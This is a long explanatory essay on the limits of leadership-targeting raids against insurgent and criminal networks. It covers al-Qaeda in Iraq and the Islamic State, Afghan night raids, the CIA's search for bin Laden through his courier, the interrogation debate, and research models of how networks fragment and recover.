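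By September 2014 the CIA estimated that the Islamic State had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria. If it had 700 members at the end of 2011, it doubled about every six or seven months. Both numbers are rough, and some of the growth came from absorbing fighters who already belonged to other groups. But even if the starting figure was several times larger, the raids had not destroyed the group's ability to recruit.

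Much of the group's recovery began before the Americans left. Raids that ended in capture removed people only while they stayed in prison, and from 2009 the authorities released thousands of prisoners, some of whom had made contact with the group there. One man whom the Americans had held from 2004 to 2007 joined the group a year after his release, became its military commander in Baghdad, and helped plan two deadly bombings of government ministries in August 2009. The group also bribed guards and police officers to free its members.

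After American and Awakening forces had driven the group underground by early 2008, its leaders gave high priority to attacking influential local members of the Awakening, according to War on the Rocks. *Stopping an Awakening in Iraq Before It Can Start* (Ignatius, 2014) cites Whiteside's count of at least 1,345 Awakening members killed since 2009. In July 2012, Baghdadi publicly offered forgiveness to those who repented. Survivors could rejoin the group or remain targets, and the Americans who had protected them had left.

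Whiteside (2016) argues in *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare* that defeating the Awakening was the key to the Islamic State's later control of most Sunni areas. In another article, he says the Awakening had badly splintered the group's Sunni rivals. If so, the Awakening, which nearly destroyed al-Qaeda in Iraq, also left it with weaker competitors when it recovered.

The Iraqi government made this easier. It had promised jobs to the Sons of Iraq, who numbered more than 90,000 at their peak, but fewer than 10,000 received posts in the security services. Shultz cites officials who said that by October 2010 hundreds appeared to have joined the insurgents, bringing their knowledge of the American military. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki replaced capable Sunni officers with loyal Shiite ones. He also used Iraq's special operations force, which had raided alongside Task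 Force 714, against his political opponents.

From the summer of 2012 to the summer of 2013, the group carried out 24 major suicide bombings and eight prison breaks, according to a U.S. House of Representatives (2013) hearing. The prison breaks gave it back some of the experienced people it had lost in earlier raids. In June 2014 it took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in six days, routing 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police officers.

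Shultz blames the American withdrawal for much of this. Senior American officers had asked in early 2011 to keep at least 20,000 troops in Iraq, but the White House wanted far fewer and insisted that Iraq's parliament grant the troops legal immunity. The two governments never reached an agreement. Critics reply that the United States had not won in the first place, because only Iraqis could settle the political conflict that fed the insurgency.

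Both arguments have some force. In the earlier example, 300 raids a month hold a network at 267 operatives. If the raids stop while it keeps recruiting 60 people a month, it will pass 400 in just over two months, so ending the pressure is dangerous even when the group looks beaten. But in Iraq the raids ended at about the same time as the protection of the Sons of Iraq, while Maliki was driving Sunnis out of the army and civil war in Syria was opening new territory to the group. A remaining American force could have slowed the recovery, but it would have had to stay until the politics changed, and nobody knew how long that would take.

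McChrystal and Sacolick drew much the same lesson, telling Shultz that raids could keep such a group weak while others worked on a political settlement, but could not permanently defeat it. But they said this after Mosul had fallen, when the campaign's limits were plain.

### Night raids in Afghanistan

American special operations forces had raided in Afghanistan since 2001, but the pace rose sharply after McChrystal took command of the international forces there in June 2009, and this continued under Petraeus, who replaced him a year later. In *The Cost of Kill/Capture* (2011), the Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office, an Afghan research organization, reported that night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. They estimated that 12 to 20 raids took place every night in 2011. That is 360 to 600 a month, more than Task Force 714 carried out at its peak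 in Iraq.

In August 2010 the international command in Afghanistan said that in 90 days its special operations forces had killed or captured 365 insurgent leaders, killed 1,031 other fighters and captured 1,355 more. That is about four leaders a day, a rate that should have emptied the upper ranks of most organizations.

The tallies depended on a loose definition of a leader. *A Knock on the Door* (2011), by Alex Strick van Linschoten and Felix Kuehn, examined 3,771 of the command's press releases from December 2009 to September 2011, which reported at least 3,873 people killed and 7,146 detained. The releases sometimes described the same man as both a leader and a "facilitator", and used "leader" so broadly that the researchers considered the word almost meaningless. Such a count measures how active the raiders were, but not whether they removed people the Taliban would struggle to replace.

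The Taliban did replace the leaders they lost. A 2009 CIA assessment, which WikiLeaks published in 2014, rated their ability to do so as high, especially at the middle levels. In *The Taliban at War* (2013), Theo Farrell and Antonio Giustozzi used interviews with Taliban commanders and fighters to study Helmand, the southern province where British and American troops fought some of their hardest battles. They found that the Taliban responded to heavy losses by tightening central control over field commanders and relying more on roadside bombs, which exposed fewer fighters.

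The replacements may also have been harder to negotiate with. Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, who had lived in Kandahar, warned in *Separating the Taliban from al-Qaeda* (2011) that the campaign was removing older commanders and making way for younger, more ideological ones. McChrystal had counted on al-Qaeda in Iraq growing weaker as younger, less experienced men took over. But in Afghanistan, where the United States eventually sought a settlement, losing older commanders with local ties could also make peace less likely.

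### Wrong targets and civilian deaths

The international command defended night raids as the safest way to capture insurgents, and said that its troops fired no shots in more than 80 percent of them. United Nations figures partly support this. The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded 63 civilian deaths in night raids in 2011, about 2 percent of the 3,021 it counted in the war that year, and attributed most of the others to insurgents. But investigators often could not reach raided villages, so the true number of civilian deaths in raids was probably higher.

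The raids did harm beyond the deaths they caused. The Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office found that raiders detained many noncombatants and sometimes held much of a village for questioning. They also found that the raiders' intelligence and conduct had improved, but the raids had become so frequent that Afghan anger continued to grow. Afghans especially resented armed foreigners entering homes at night while women and children slept.

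Some raids struck the wrong people. In February 2010, American troops raided a house near Gardez, in eastern Afghanistan, where a family was celebrating the naming of a baby. They killed a police commander, his brother and three women, two of them pregnant. The international command at first said the troops had found the women already dead, and it admitted responsibility only weeks later.

A strike in Takhar province shows that careful surveillance can still lead to the wrong target. In September 2010, an American airstrike on an election campaign convoy killed Zabet Amanullah and nine other people. The military said it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official it had tracked by phone and believed to be using Amanullah's name. Kate Clark's investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, *The Takhar Attack* (2011), found that Amanullah was a different man, a former Taliban commander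 who had given up fighting and was living openly in Kabul, and that Amin was alive in Pakistan. Analysts had followed the phone for months without asking people who knew its owner. The military still insisted that it had killed the right man.

The best-known figures on mistaken targets come from leaked military slides about Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in Afghanistan's mountainous northeast. The Intercept published the slides in *The Drone Papers* (2015). Airstrikes in the operation killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013, only 35 of them intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

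These numbers cover airstrikes, so they do not measure the accuracy of night raids, in which troops could see people's faces and take prisoners. They also do not show how many of the dead were civilians, because someone killed beside a Taliban commander might have been a bodyguard or a neighbor. According to The Intercept's source, the military counted anyone killed who was not the target as an enemy unless evidence later showed otherwise. That practice would hide mistakes from the people who most needed to know about them.

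Afghan units later carried out more of the raids, with less outside scrutiny. In *The Night Raids* (ProPublica, 2022), the journalist Lynzy Billing investigated one such unit, which the CIA trained and supported. She identified at least 452 civilians killed in 107 of its raids over four years, or about four per raid. She counted only raids in which civilians died, so this is not an average for all of the unit's operations. But the total casts doubt on any claim that raiding was nearly harmless.

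### Why the two wars ended differently

Foreign troops and night raids weakened the Taliban in places, and by 2012 they had pushed the group out of parts of Helmand and neighboring Kandahar. The gains did not last after most of those troops left. In May 2016 an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, and the group named his successor within days. The United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its remaining forces, and the Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021. After years of losses, the Taliban could still field an army and govern a country. Their victory does not prove that the raids were useless, because the Afghan government's corruption and its army's dependence on American support contributed heavily to the collapse.

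The largest difference from Iraq was that Afghanistan had no Awakening. Biddle and colleagues noted this in 2012 and warned that reinforcements there should not be expected to work as they had in Iraq. The United States did arm village militias against the Taliban, but their members were mostly villagers with little training, and recruiting them took no fighters from the Taliban. Many of the Sons of Iraq had been experienced insurgents who changed sides with their commanders, which reduced the enemy's numbers and exposed the insurgents who remained.

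The Taliban also had safer places to recover. Their senior leaders lived in Pakistan, where American troops could not raid as they did in Afghanistan, and commanders could cross the border to rest or hide. Al-Qaeda in Iraq brought in recruits through Syria, but its leaders were mostly inside Iraq, within reach of Task Force 714. It had also alienated many of the Sunnis it lived among by killing their elders and taking their smuggling income. The Taliban could be brutal too, but they had deep roots in many rural communities and faced no rival insurgency large enough to turn against them.

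In both countries, the insurgents took territory quickly once American forces had left or were leaving. But the Islamic State never captured Baghdad. American aircraft and special operations troops returned to Iraq in 2014 and helped Iraqi forces retake Mosul in 2017, while no foreign army returned to rescue the Afghan government.

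## How was Osama bin Laden found, and what did his death change?

The CIA found Osama bin Laden by identifying the courier who carried his messages and following that man home. The search lasted more than nine years, from bin Laden's escape into Pakistan in December 2001 to the raid that killed him on May 2, 2011. Al-Qaeda survived his death, but its central leadership now matters less than its affiliates, especially those in Africa.

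### From Tora Bora to the courier

In early December 2001, American officers had good reason to think bin Laden was in Tora Bora, a cave complex in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Fewer than 100 American commandos were there, and they depended on air strikes and Afghan militias to trap him. CIA officers asked for American troops to block the routes into Pakistan. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, did not send them, and later said he had been unsure bin Laden was there. In 2009 the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee concluded that bin Laden had walked out of Tora Bora around December 16.

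His escape made the search much larger. Troops might have sealed off one stretch of mountains, but nobody could search every house in Pakistan, a country of about 150 million people. Intercepting calls and emails was of little use, because bin Laden had given up his satellite phone in the late 1990s and lived in Pakistan without a phone or the internet. Trusted people carried his letters and recorded speeches out by hand. Drones could not help without a specific place to watch.

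This arrangement protected bin Laden by shifting much of the risk to his courier. A courier has to know where his employer lives and meet the people who receive the messages, some of whom may later be captured. He may also need a phone.

Bin Laden's courier was Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, whose real name was Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed. In December 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee released a study of the CIA's secret prisons, in which it reconstructed the agency's pursuit of him.

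| Date | What the CIA learned | Where the lead came from |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2002 | A phone number linked to al-Kuwaiti | Intercepted calls |
| June 2002 | He often traveled to meet bin Laden | Another government's prisoner |
| January 2004 | He was bin Laden's "closest assistant" | Hassan Ghul, a prisoner of the CIA |
| 2007 | A name that led to his family | A new look at another government's interrogations from 2002 |
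| 2009 | A man in one area of Pakistan was probably al-Kuwaiti | Comparison with old voice recordings |
| August 2010 | He lived in a compound in Abbottabad | Tracking |

Two of these leads had looked like failures. Al-Kuwaiti stopped using the phone in 2002, but analysts used recordings of his calls to recognize his voice seven years later. The name analysts found in 2007 belonged to his dead brother, but it helped them identify the family and then al-Kuwaiti's own name.

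Once the CIA had a good idea of who al-Kuwaiti was, it chose not to seize him. In a May 2008 cable, headquarters called detaining him a "last resort", because no prisoner had ever given the agency useful information on where bin Laden was. Arresting the courier would also have warned bin Laden to move. Task Force 714 could raid one house to find the next, but if the CIA had raided too early, it might have lost its best route to bin Laden.

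### Did coercive interrogation help?

Within days of bin Laden's death, CIA officials told Congress that prisoners in the agency's custody had provided the "tipoff" about the courier. In the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, a prisoner identifies al-Kuwaiti after interrogators torture him. The Commercial Dispatch compares this story with the committee's very different account. The dispute is over what the CIA called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included sleep deprivation and waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning.

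The committee found that the CIA was already pursuing al-Kuwaiti by the end of 2002, before any of its own prisoners had mentioned him. The most accurate account from a CIA prisoner came from Ghul in January 2004, before the agency used the techniques on him. One officer recalled that Ghul "sang like a tweetie bird". Ghul named al-Kuwaiti as one of three men likely to be with bin Laden. He also guessed, almost correctly, that bin Laden was living in a house with a family somewhere in Pakistan, with only one or two guards.

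The CIA then moved Ghul to another prison, where interrogators stripped him and made him stand against a wall with his hands above his head for 40 minutes. They asked headquarters for permission to use the harsher techniques and received it the same day. According to the committee, he added nothing of substance about the courier.

Some of the prisoners the CIA treated most harshly misled it. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times. He later insisted al-Kuwaiti was not a courier and had devoted himself to his family since marrying in 2002. Abu Faraj al-Libi, another senior figure, swore he had never heard of al-Kuwaiti.

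In May 2011 the CIA gave Congress a list of 12 prisoners who had linked the courier Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden, and said it had used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on nine of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that five of the nine had talked about al-Kuwaiti beforehand. Three gave information the CIA itself judged false. The ninth, Abu Zubaydah, offered only speculation, three years after his waterboarding.

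The CIA had replied to an earlier version of the study in June 2013. It argued that the reports from 2002 did not distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many others who had known bin Laden before the group fled Afghanistan. It said Mohammed's nephew Ammar al-Baluchi was the first to reveal that al-Kuwaiti carried bin Laden's messages, after the agency had used the techniques on him. It also said that Ghul became more specific after they were used on him, describing a letter that al-Kuwaiti had delivered in late 2003. The agency argued that Mohammed's and Abu Faraj's lies helped too, because they suggested that the two men were protecting someone important.

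The argument about lies is reasonable, but the CIA could recognize the lies only because it had better information from other people. Baluchi's evidence is also less reliable than the reply suggests. He admitted inventing information under the techniques, and in January 2004 he took back his statement that al-Kuwaiti was a courier. The CIA played down the old phone number because al-Kuwaiti had stopped using it, but in October 2013 it confirmed to the committee that the recordings used to identify his voice had come from that phone.

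The committee's study also has limits. Democratic staff wrote it from documents, without interviewing the CIA officers involved, and six Republican senators, including Chambliss and Burr, dissented in *Minority Views*. But even the CIA concedes that it is "impossible to know in hindsight" whether it could have learned the same things without the techniques, a much weaker claim than its officials made in 2011. Prisoners helped find bin Laden, but there is little evidence that coercing them was necessary.

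### How likely was it that he was there?

The compound in Abbottabad was less than a mile from Pakistan's main military academy. It was much larger than the houses nearby and had walls up to 18 feet high. It had no phone or internet connection, and the residents burned their trash. Al-Kuwaiti and his brother lived there with their families, as did a third family whose members almost never went out. A tall man sometimes walked in the yard, but nobody got a clear picture of his face. The CIA had a Pakistani doctor run a vaccination drive in the hope of collecting DNA from bin Laden's children, but it failed to get any.

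All of this fit bin Laden, but it could also have fit a drug dealer or another wanted militant. Analysts had overheard al-Kuwaiti say on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". He might have meant al-Qaeda, or the analysts might have misunderstood him.

In March 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes their answers from the journalist Mark Bowden's account. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 percent. Most people were near 80 percent, and a few were as low as 40 or even 30. Obama complained that these were "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and eventually treated the chance as 50 percent.

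People can study the same evidence and reach very different estimates because they start from different assumptions. Suppose the clues at the compound were nine times as likely to appear if bin Laden lived there as if someone else did. An analyst who began with a 5 percent estimate that he lived there should end at 32 percent. One who began at 10 percent should end at 50, and one who began at 30 should end at 79. Morell started out cautious because he had worked on the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

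Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have received a single figure. They compare the choice to drawing a marble from one of two indistinguishable urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. The chance of drawing red is 60 percent, the average of the two. If there is reason to think the marble is twice as likely to come from the 80 percent urn, the chance rises to 67 percent. They argue that for someone who must decide now, a range of estimates always amounts to one number, so the analysts might as well calculate it.

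The simple average of the four estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, is 69 percent. To arrive at 50 percent, Obama would have had to give the lowest estimate eight and a half times as much weight as each of the others. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the lowest estimate deserved less weight than the others, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence. In a radio interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

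That judgment may be too hard on the Red Team. The people who built the case had spent years hoping to find bin Laden, and a group told to doubt them could have corrected their optimism. Friedman and Zeckhauser admit that the team leader's estimate of 95 percent may have been too high, and perhaps was even meant to push the president into acting. If so, both extremes deserve less weight, and the answer stays close to 70 percent.

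Averaging also works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of war at 5 percent. One then learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced military exercises and moves to 40. If the discoveries are independent, someone who knows about both should say about 84 percent, far above either estimate. This was less of a problem in the Abbottabad debate because, according to Morell, everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

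Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that he estimated the odds at 50 percent. Kay may well be right about what Obama meant, but a president still needs to judge whether the chance of success is good enough.

The required chance depends on what is at stake. If a successful raid is worth B and a raid on the wrong house costs C, then with a probability p that bin Laden is there, the raid is worthwhile when

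p × B > (1 − p) × C.

At 50 percent, the raid made sense only if success would do more good than failure would do harm. At 69 percent, it made sense even if the harm was up to 2.2 times as great as the good. The difference would therefore have changed the decision only for a president who thought failure would do somewhat more harm than success would do good. Obama approved the raid even though he called it a coin flip, so a higher estimate would presumably have led him to the same choice.

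He also had to decide whether to wait for more evidence, at the risk that bin Laden would learn of the surveillance and leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that labeling an estimate "low" or "medium" confidence does not help with that decision. They would have analysts explain how much the estimate could change, and how soon. For example, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the house. Suppose also that, within a month, analysts have a 35 percent chance of confirming that he is there, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. Waiting a month would then halve the 30 percent risk of raiding the wrong house. If new evidence is unlikely, waiting only gives bin Laden more time to escape.

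The outcome cannot show whose estimate was best. Bin Laden's presence at the compound favors the team leader's estimate of 95 percent over the Red Team's 40 percent, but events with a 40 percent chance also happen often.

### The raid and the captured letters

Obama approved the raid on April 29. His advisers had also considered bombing the house, but that might have left no proof of bin Laden's death and would have destroyed any papers inside. Shortly after midnight on May 2, two helicopters took 23 Navy SEALs, an interpreter and a dog from Afghanistan to Abbottabad. The United States had not told Pakistan. One helicopter crash-landed in the compound, but nobody aboard was seriously hurt. The SEALs killed bin Laden, one of his sons, al-Kuwaiti, al-Kuwaiti's brother and the brother's wife. They left after about 40 minutes with computers, storage drives and papers.

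Less than a week later, an American intelligence official called the house "an active command and control center". The letters found there suggest that bin Laden was trying to run al-Qaeda but often could not. Nelly Lahoud, who studied them for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later for her book *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), concludes that he lost contact with the organization after fleeing Afghanistan and did not regain it until 2004. Even then, an exchange of letters with his subordinates could take months.

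Bin Laden still had some authority over appointments and policy. When the head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen suggested that Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher, replace him, bin Laden preferred to keep the existing leader and asked for more information about Awlaki. He also told al-Shabaab, an allied group in Somalia, to keep its loyalty to al-Qaeda secret. Al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda announced their merger in February 2012, nine months after his death.

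His operational orders achieved less. He wanted his men to shoot down aircraft carrying Obama or General Petraeus over Afghanistan, but they never carried out such an attack. He complained repeatedly that affiliates were killing Muslim civilians and damaging al-Qaeda's reputation. He also advised his men to leave Pakistan's tribal areas because of American drone strikes. By 2011 his secrecy had kept him alive for almost a decade but had left him with much less control over the people acting in his name. Al-Qaeda therefore lost more in authority than in day-to-day command when he died.

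The papers also helped those hunting al-Qaeda, much as captured material had in Iraq. The CIA says they improved its understanding of Adnan el-Shukrijumah, who had lived in Florida and become an important planner of al-Qaeda's attacks abroad. Pakistani troops killed him in 2014.

### Did al-Qaeda take revenge?

Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation?*, looked for signs of revenge after American forces killed four prominent figures: Zarqawi in 2006, Abu Ayyub al-Masri in 2010, and bin Laden and Awlaki in 2011. He counted attacks by al-Qaeda and allied groups in the two months before and after each death.

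The number of attacks barely changed, with 152 before the leaders were killed and 153 after. The average number of people killed in each attack fell from 4.16 to 3.01. Among the groups that had lost a leader, attacks rose slightly, from 14 to 18, while the average number of people killed in each fell from 9.43 to 7.89. The total number of people these groups killed still rose a little, from about 132 to 142. Hepworth found no significant change in targets or methods that would point to revenge.

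He also reports that a statistical model supports the fall in deaths per attack, but its results are harder to interpret than he suggests. Once the model accounts for the type of attack, deaths per attack move in opposite directions for groups that lost a leader and for the other groups, so it cannot show a decline in both.

The study is too small to show much about the effect of bin Laden's death alone. It combines four deaths, two of them in Iraq, where the war was changing for many other reasons. It also treats Awlaki as the head of the Yemeni branch, although bin Laden had left someone else in that post. Two months may be long enough to plan a local bombing, but a complex attack abroad can take years.

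Individual acts of revenge may also not show up in an average. On May 13, 2011, suicide bombers killed more than 80 people, most of them paramilitary recruits, at Shabqadar in northwestern Pakistan. The Pakistani Taliban said the attack was revenge for bin Laden's death, but they had carried out many such bombings before and might have attacked anyway. Similarly, Hepworth suggests that the groups he studied may already have been attacking as much as their resources allowed.

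### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden

Al-Qaeda took about six weeks to announce that Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's Egyptian deputy, would succeed him. The transition was orderly, but Zawahiri could not make the affiliates obey. In 2013 Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, tried to take over its Syrian branch, the Nusra Front. Baghdadi refused Zawahiri's order to stay in Iraq, and al-Qaeda disowned his group in February 2014, four months before the group captured Mosul. Bin Laden might have commanded more respect, but he had also struggled to control distant affiliates, so it is hard to blame the split on his death.

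The Nusra Front also left al-Qaeda. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, announced the break in 2016 and later merged his forces into Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, and he became president. In July 2025 Reuters reported that United Nations monitors had seen no active ties that year between his group and al-Qaeda. The UN removed Sharaa from its terrorism sanctions list in November 2025 and his former organization in February 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent research organization.

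An American drone killed Zawahiri on July 31, 2022, on the balcony of a house in Kabul. American officials said they had traced his family to the house and watched it for months, until they knew his habits. They had found bin Laden through a courier rather than relatives. Al-Qaeda did not announce a successor to Zawahiri in the months that followed. By early 2023, most governments that advised the UN monitors regarded Saif al-Adl, an Egyptian living in Iran, as its leader in practice.

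In their latest report, which covers the period to June 2026, the monitors describe al-Qaeda's senior leadership as marginalized and its ability to organize attacks abroad as unclear, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. The threat grew in South Asia and in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. The monitors also report that al-Qaeda is working with the Afghan and Pakistani Taliban to threaten Pakistan, according to FDD's *UN report* (2026).

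About two-thirds of al-Qaeda and Islamic State fighters are now in Africa, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026). The monitors also traced a $50 million ransom to al-Qaeda's senior leaders from JNIM, its affiliate in the Sahel. If the money reached them, they have the means to rebuild and more influence over at least one powerful affiliate than "marginalized" suggests.

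## Which members of a hidden network matter most?

The members who matter most are those whose loss does damage that the group cannot quickly repair. They are often brokers, who connect parts of the network that have no other contact, or specialists with rare skills. The top leader may be neither. Researchers can identify these people on a complete map of a network, but real maps have gaps, and groups form new links after losing a member.

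### Measuring a member's importance

Analysts draw a network as nodes (people) joined by links (contact between them). The simplest measure of a person's importance is degree, the number of people he has links with. Another is betweenness, which counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others and is high for brokers. Martonosi, Altner and colleagues (2011), in *A New Framework for Network Disruption*, list both among the most common measures, along with closeness, which reflects how few steps a person needs to reach everyone else.

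A person can have few links and still be an important broker. Suppose a network has two cells of five people. Everyone knows everyone else in their own cell, and an eleventh member, a courier, knows one person in each. The courier has two links, fewer than anyone else, but every message between the cells has to pass through him. Bin Laden's courier held a similar position.

A measure called fragmentation, or F, shows how much damage a removal does. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, use it in this form:

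F = 1 − Σ s(s − 1) / n(n − 1).

Here n is the number of people left. They divide into one or more components, groups whose members can still reach one another directly or through others, and s is the size of each component. F is the share of all pairs of remaining people who can no longer reach each other. It is 0 if everyone can still reach everyone else and 1 if nobody can reach anybody.

Removing the courier leaves ten people in two components of five, so F = 1 − (5 × 4 + 5 × 4) / (10 × 9), or about 0.56. Removing a cell member who does not know the courier leaves ten people who can all still reach one another, so F = 0.

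| Person removed | Links | Pairs of other members who depend on this person | F after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2 | 25 of 45 | 0.56 |
| One of the courier's two contacts | 5 | 24 of 45 | 0.53 |
| Any other cell member | 4 | 0 of 45 | 0 |

Pursuers who cannot find the courier would therefore do nearly as well to target either of his contacts. But they could not identify the contacts by counting links alone unless their count was exact, because each contact has five links and the other cell members have four.

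The damage is also easy to undo. If one member of the first cell finds a way to reach one member of the second after the courier's arrest, that single new link lets all ten people reach one another again, and F returns to 0. The group has still lost a courier and taken some risk to replace him.

Behzadan and Munir applied the measure to a map of al-Qaeda's leadership. They trained a learning algorithm to choose which people to remove to break up the network, and fragmentation reached 71 percent after four removals. The algorithm chose Khalid Sheikh Mohammed first, then Zawahiri, bin Laden and Zarqawi. Removing people in order of betweenness would have started with bin Laden and done less damage at every step. Behzadan and Munir argue that killing bin Laden first would only have put Zawahiri in his place.

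They could not check the result against what would have happened. The United States and its partners captured or killed all four men, but over a period from 2003 to 2022. Al-Qaeda had years between these losses to find successors and build new links, and it survived the loss of all four.

### Making leaders harder to replace

Pursuers may want to weaken a group's ability to replace its leader instead of breaking the group apart. In *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks* (2012), Callahan, Shakarian and colleagues proposed removing potential successors before removing the leader. They call the removal of successors a shaping operation.

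To choose the targets, Callahan and colleagues use network-wide centrality, which measures how heavily a group's links concentrate on one person. They subtract each member's number of links from the best-connected member's number, add up the differences, and divide by the largest total possible in a group of that size. The score is 1 if everyone deals only with a single coordinator, and 0 if everyone has the same number of links. They assume that a low score means several people are well enough connected to take over. In one of their examples, two leaders direct two attack cells of four people each, and the score is 0.33. Removing either leader raises it to 0.57, because the other no longer has an obvious replacement.

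Callahan and colleagues tested the idea on five networks of 17 to 135 people. One came from press accounts of the 1998 bombing of the American embassy in Tanzania, and the others from classified data. A computer program repeatedly removed the person whose loss would most raise the network's centralization score. Removing 12 percent of the members raised the score by 17 to 45 percent, which in this model means the leaders became harder to replace. They warn that directly targeting the most central people can have the opposite effect, by leaving a more decentralized group with many possible successors.

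The tests show that the program can raise the score, but not that a higher score would slow a real succession. To show that, Callahan and colleagues would have had to compare scores with how long real groups took to replace their leaders. Succession also depends on things that a map of contacts leaves out, such as a candidate's reputation or the rules that al-Qaeda in Iraq adopted after Zarqawi's death.

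Breaking up a group and making its leader irreplaceable can require removing different people. In the courier example, removing the courier raises fragmentation from 0 to 0.56 but lowers network-wide centrality from 0.12 to 0. Each remaining member has four links, so on this measure anyone could take charge. Callahan and colleagues add that breaking up a group may produce smaller and deadlier ones, as they believe happened with Jaysh al-Mahdi, a Shiite militia in Iraq.

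Martonosi and colleagues suggest removing accessible members to expose a hidden leader. If messages have fewer routes around him, more of them have to go through him, and he becomes easier to detect. They simulated four kinds of network, each with 100 people. In every network, removing the right person increased the traffic that had to pass through the leader. The best single removal increased this traffic by an average of 181 percent in one kind of network, but by only about 1 percent in the kind that they say best matches the jihadist network to which al-Qaeda belonged.

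Martonosi and colleagues point out that the method would also have failed against bin Laden. His courier was his only link to the outside world, so removing members of the network could not have routed other people's messages through him.

### What the maps get wrong

All of these methods need a map of the network. In *Insurgency as Complex Network*, Ballinger (2022) built an unusually large map of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group that fought the Turkish state for decades. The group had published 19,115 photographs in online obituaries. Ballinger used face-recognition software to identify people across the photographs and linked those who appeared in the same picture. The map has 2,999 people, of whom 491 belong to its largest connected component.

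Turkey had begun targeting the PKK's leaders, but it could usually strike only when an opportunity arose by chance. It killed one commander, Sofi Nurettin, in 2021, at least five years after it began trying. To simulate such a campaign, Ballinger took the 30 most central people on the map and removed some of them at random, repeating this 1,000 times for each number of removals.

Removing three of the 30 usually made almost no difference. Removing 15 still tended to leave the network with well over 60 percent of its connectivity, measured by the size of the largest component. Even removing 27 sometimes left about 20 percent, depending on which three people remained. The PKK had a few leaders who stood out, but many other well-connected people could hold the network together without them.

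The map has obvious gaps. More than 2,500 of the people on it have no connection to the largest component, although they must have known other members. Ballinger thinks the leaders were probably more closely connected than the map shows, which would have made the real PKK even harder to break up than the simulated one.

Undetected links can also ruin a plan that depends on removing one particular person. The courier example has 25 pairs of people in different cells. Suppose each pair has a 2 percent chance of knowing each other in a way investigators have missed, perhaps as cousins or old classmates. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one hidden link is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent. With even one such link, arresting the courier would not separate the cells. Lambiotte (2025) notes that surveillance of large networks such as the Sicilian Mafia often misses critical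 communications.

Analysts can also mistake visible people for important ones. If police tap one man's phone, they record all of his calls and only a few of anyone else's, so he will look like the center of the network. Photographs have a similar bias, because they show who was willing to pose and whom others wanted to pose with. Cemil Bayik helped found the PKK and was one of three members of its executive committee, but he appears in no photograph with the other two. Ballinger attributes this to a leadership struggle that Bayik had lost. He may be right, but an analyst with only the map could not tell whether a leader had lost influence or just avoided cameras.

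Ballinger also checked whether central people on the map held high rank. He matched 126 people on the map to Turkey's lists of wanted militants and used each person's reward as a measure of rank. The number of people someone appeared with, adjusted for the number of photographs, explained 54 percent of the variation in rewards. Without the 28 people on the most-wanted list, it explained only 11 percent, and no other measure he tried explained more than 19 percent. The map was good at picking out leaders Turkey already knew, but much less useful for ranking the people below them, whom pursuers usually know least about.

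### Networks that repair themselves

A map also shows a group at one moment, or blends several years into one picture, while the group keeps changing. In 2014 Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot studied how a network of Dutch cannabis growers might recover from arrests. They combined four years of police intelligence with arrest records and identified each person's role in the business, such as running a shop that sold growing equipment or tampering with the electricity supply. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarizes the study.

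They then simulated five ways of attacking the network. Two removed people with influential positions, two removed people with valuable skills or roles, and one removed people at random. They also tried three rules for how the remaining members might replace those removed. None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. The likely reason is that the growers had never needed to organize themselves well until the arrests forced them to.

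Duijn and his coauthors still recommend sustained police pressure, because people looking for replacements have to contact others, which makes the network more visible over time. They also found that newly formed networks were easier to disrupt than established ones.

*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) uses newer Dutch police data on 295 people to build a model in which everyone reacts to the police. Each simulated person decides whether to commit crimes and whom to work with. Crime is profitable when a person's contacts, and those contacts' own contacts, can fill all the roles a job requires, but having more potential partners also makes a person more visible. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime at first, but the effect faded as those who remained adjusted. Some interventions increased crime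 while leaving the network with fewer links, which made it harder for the police to see.

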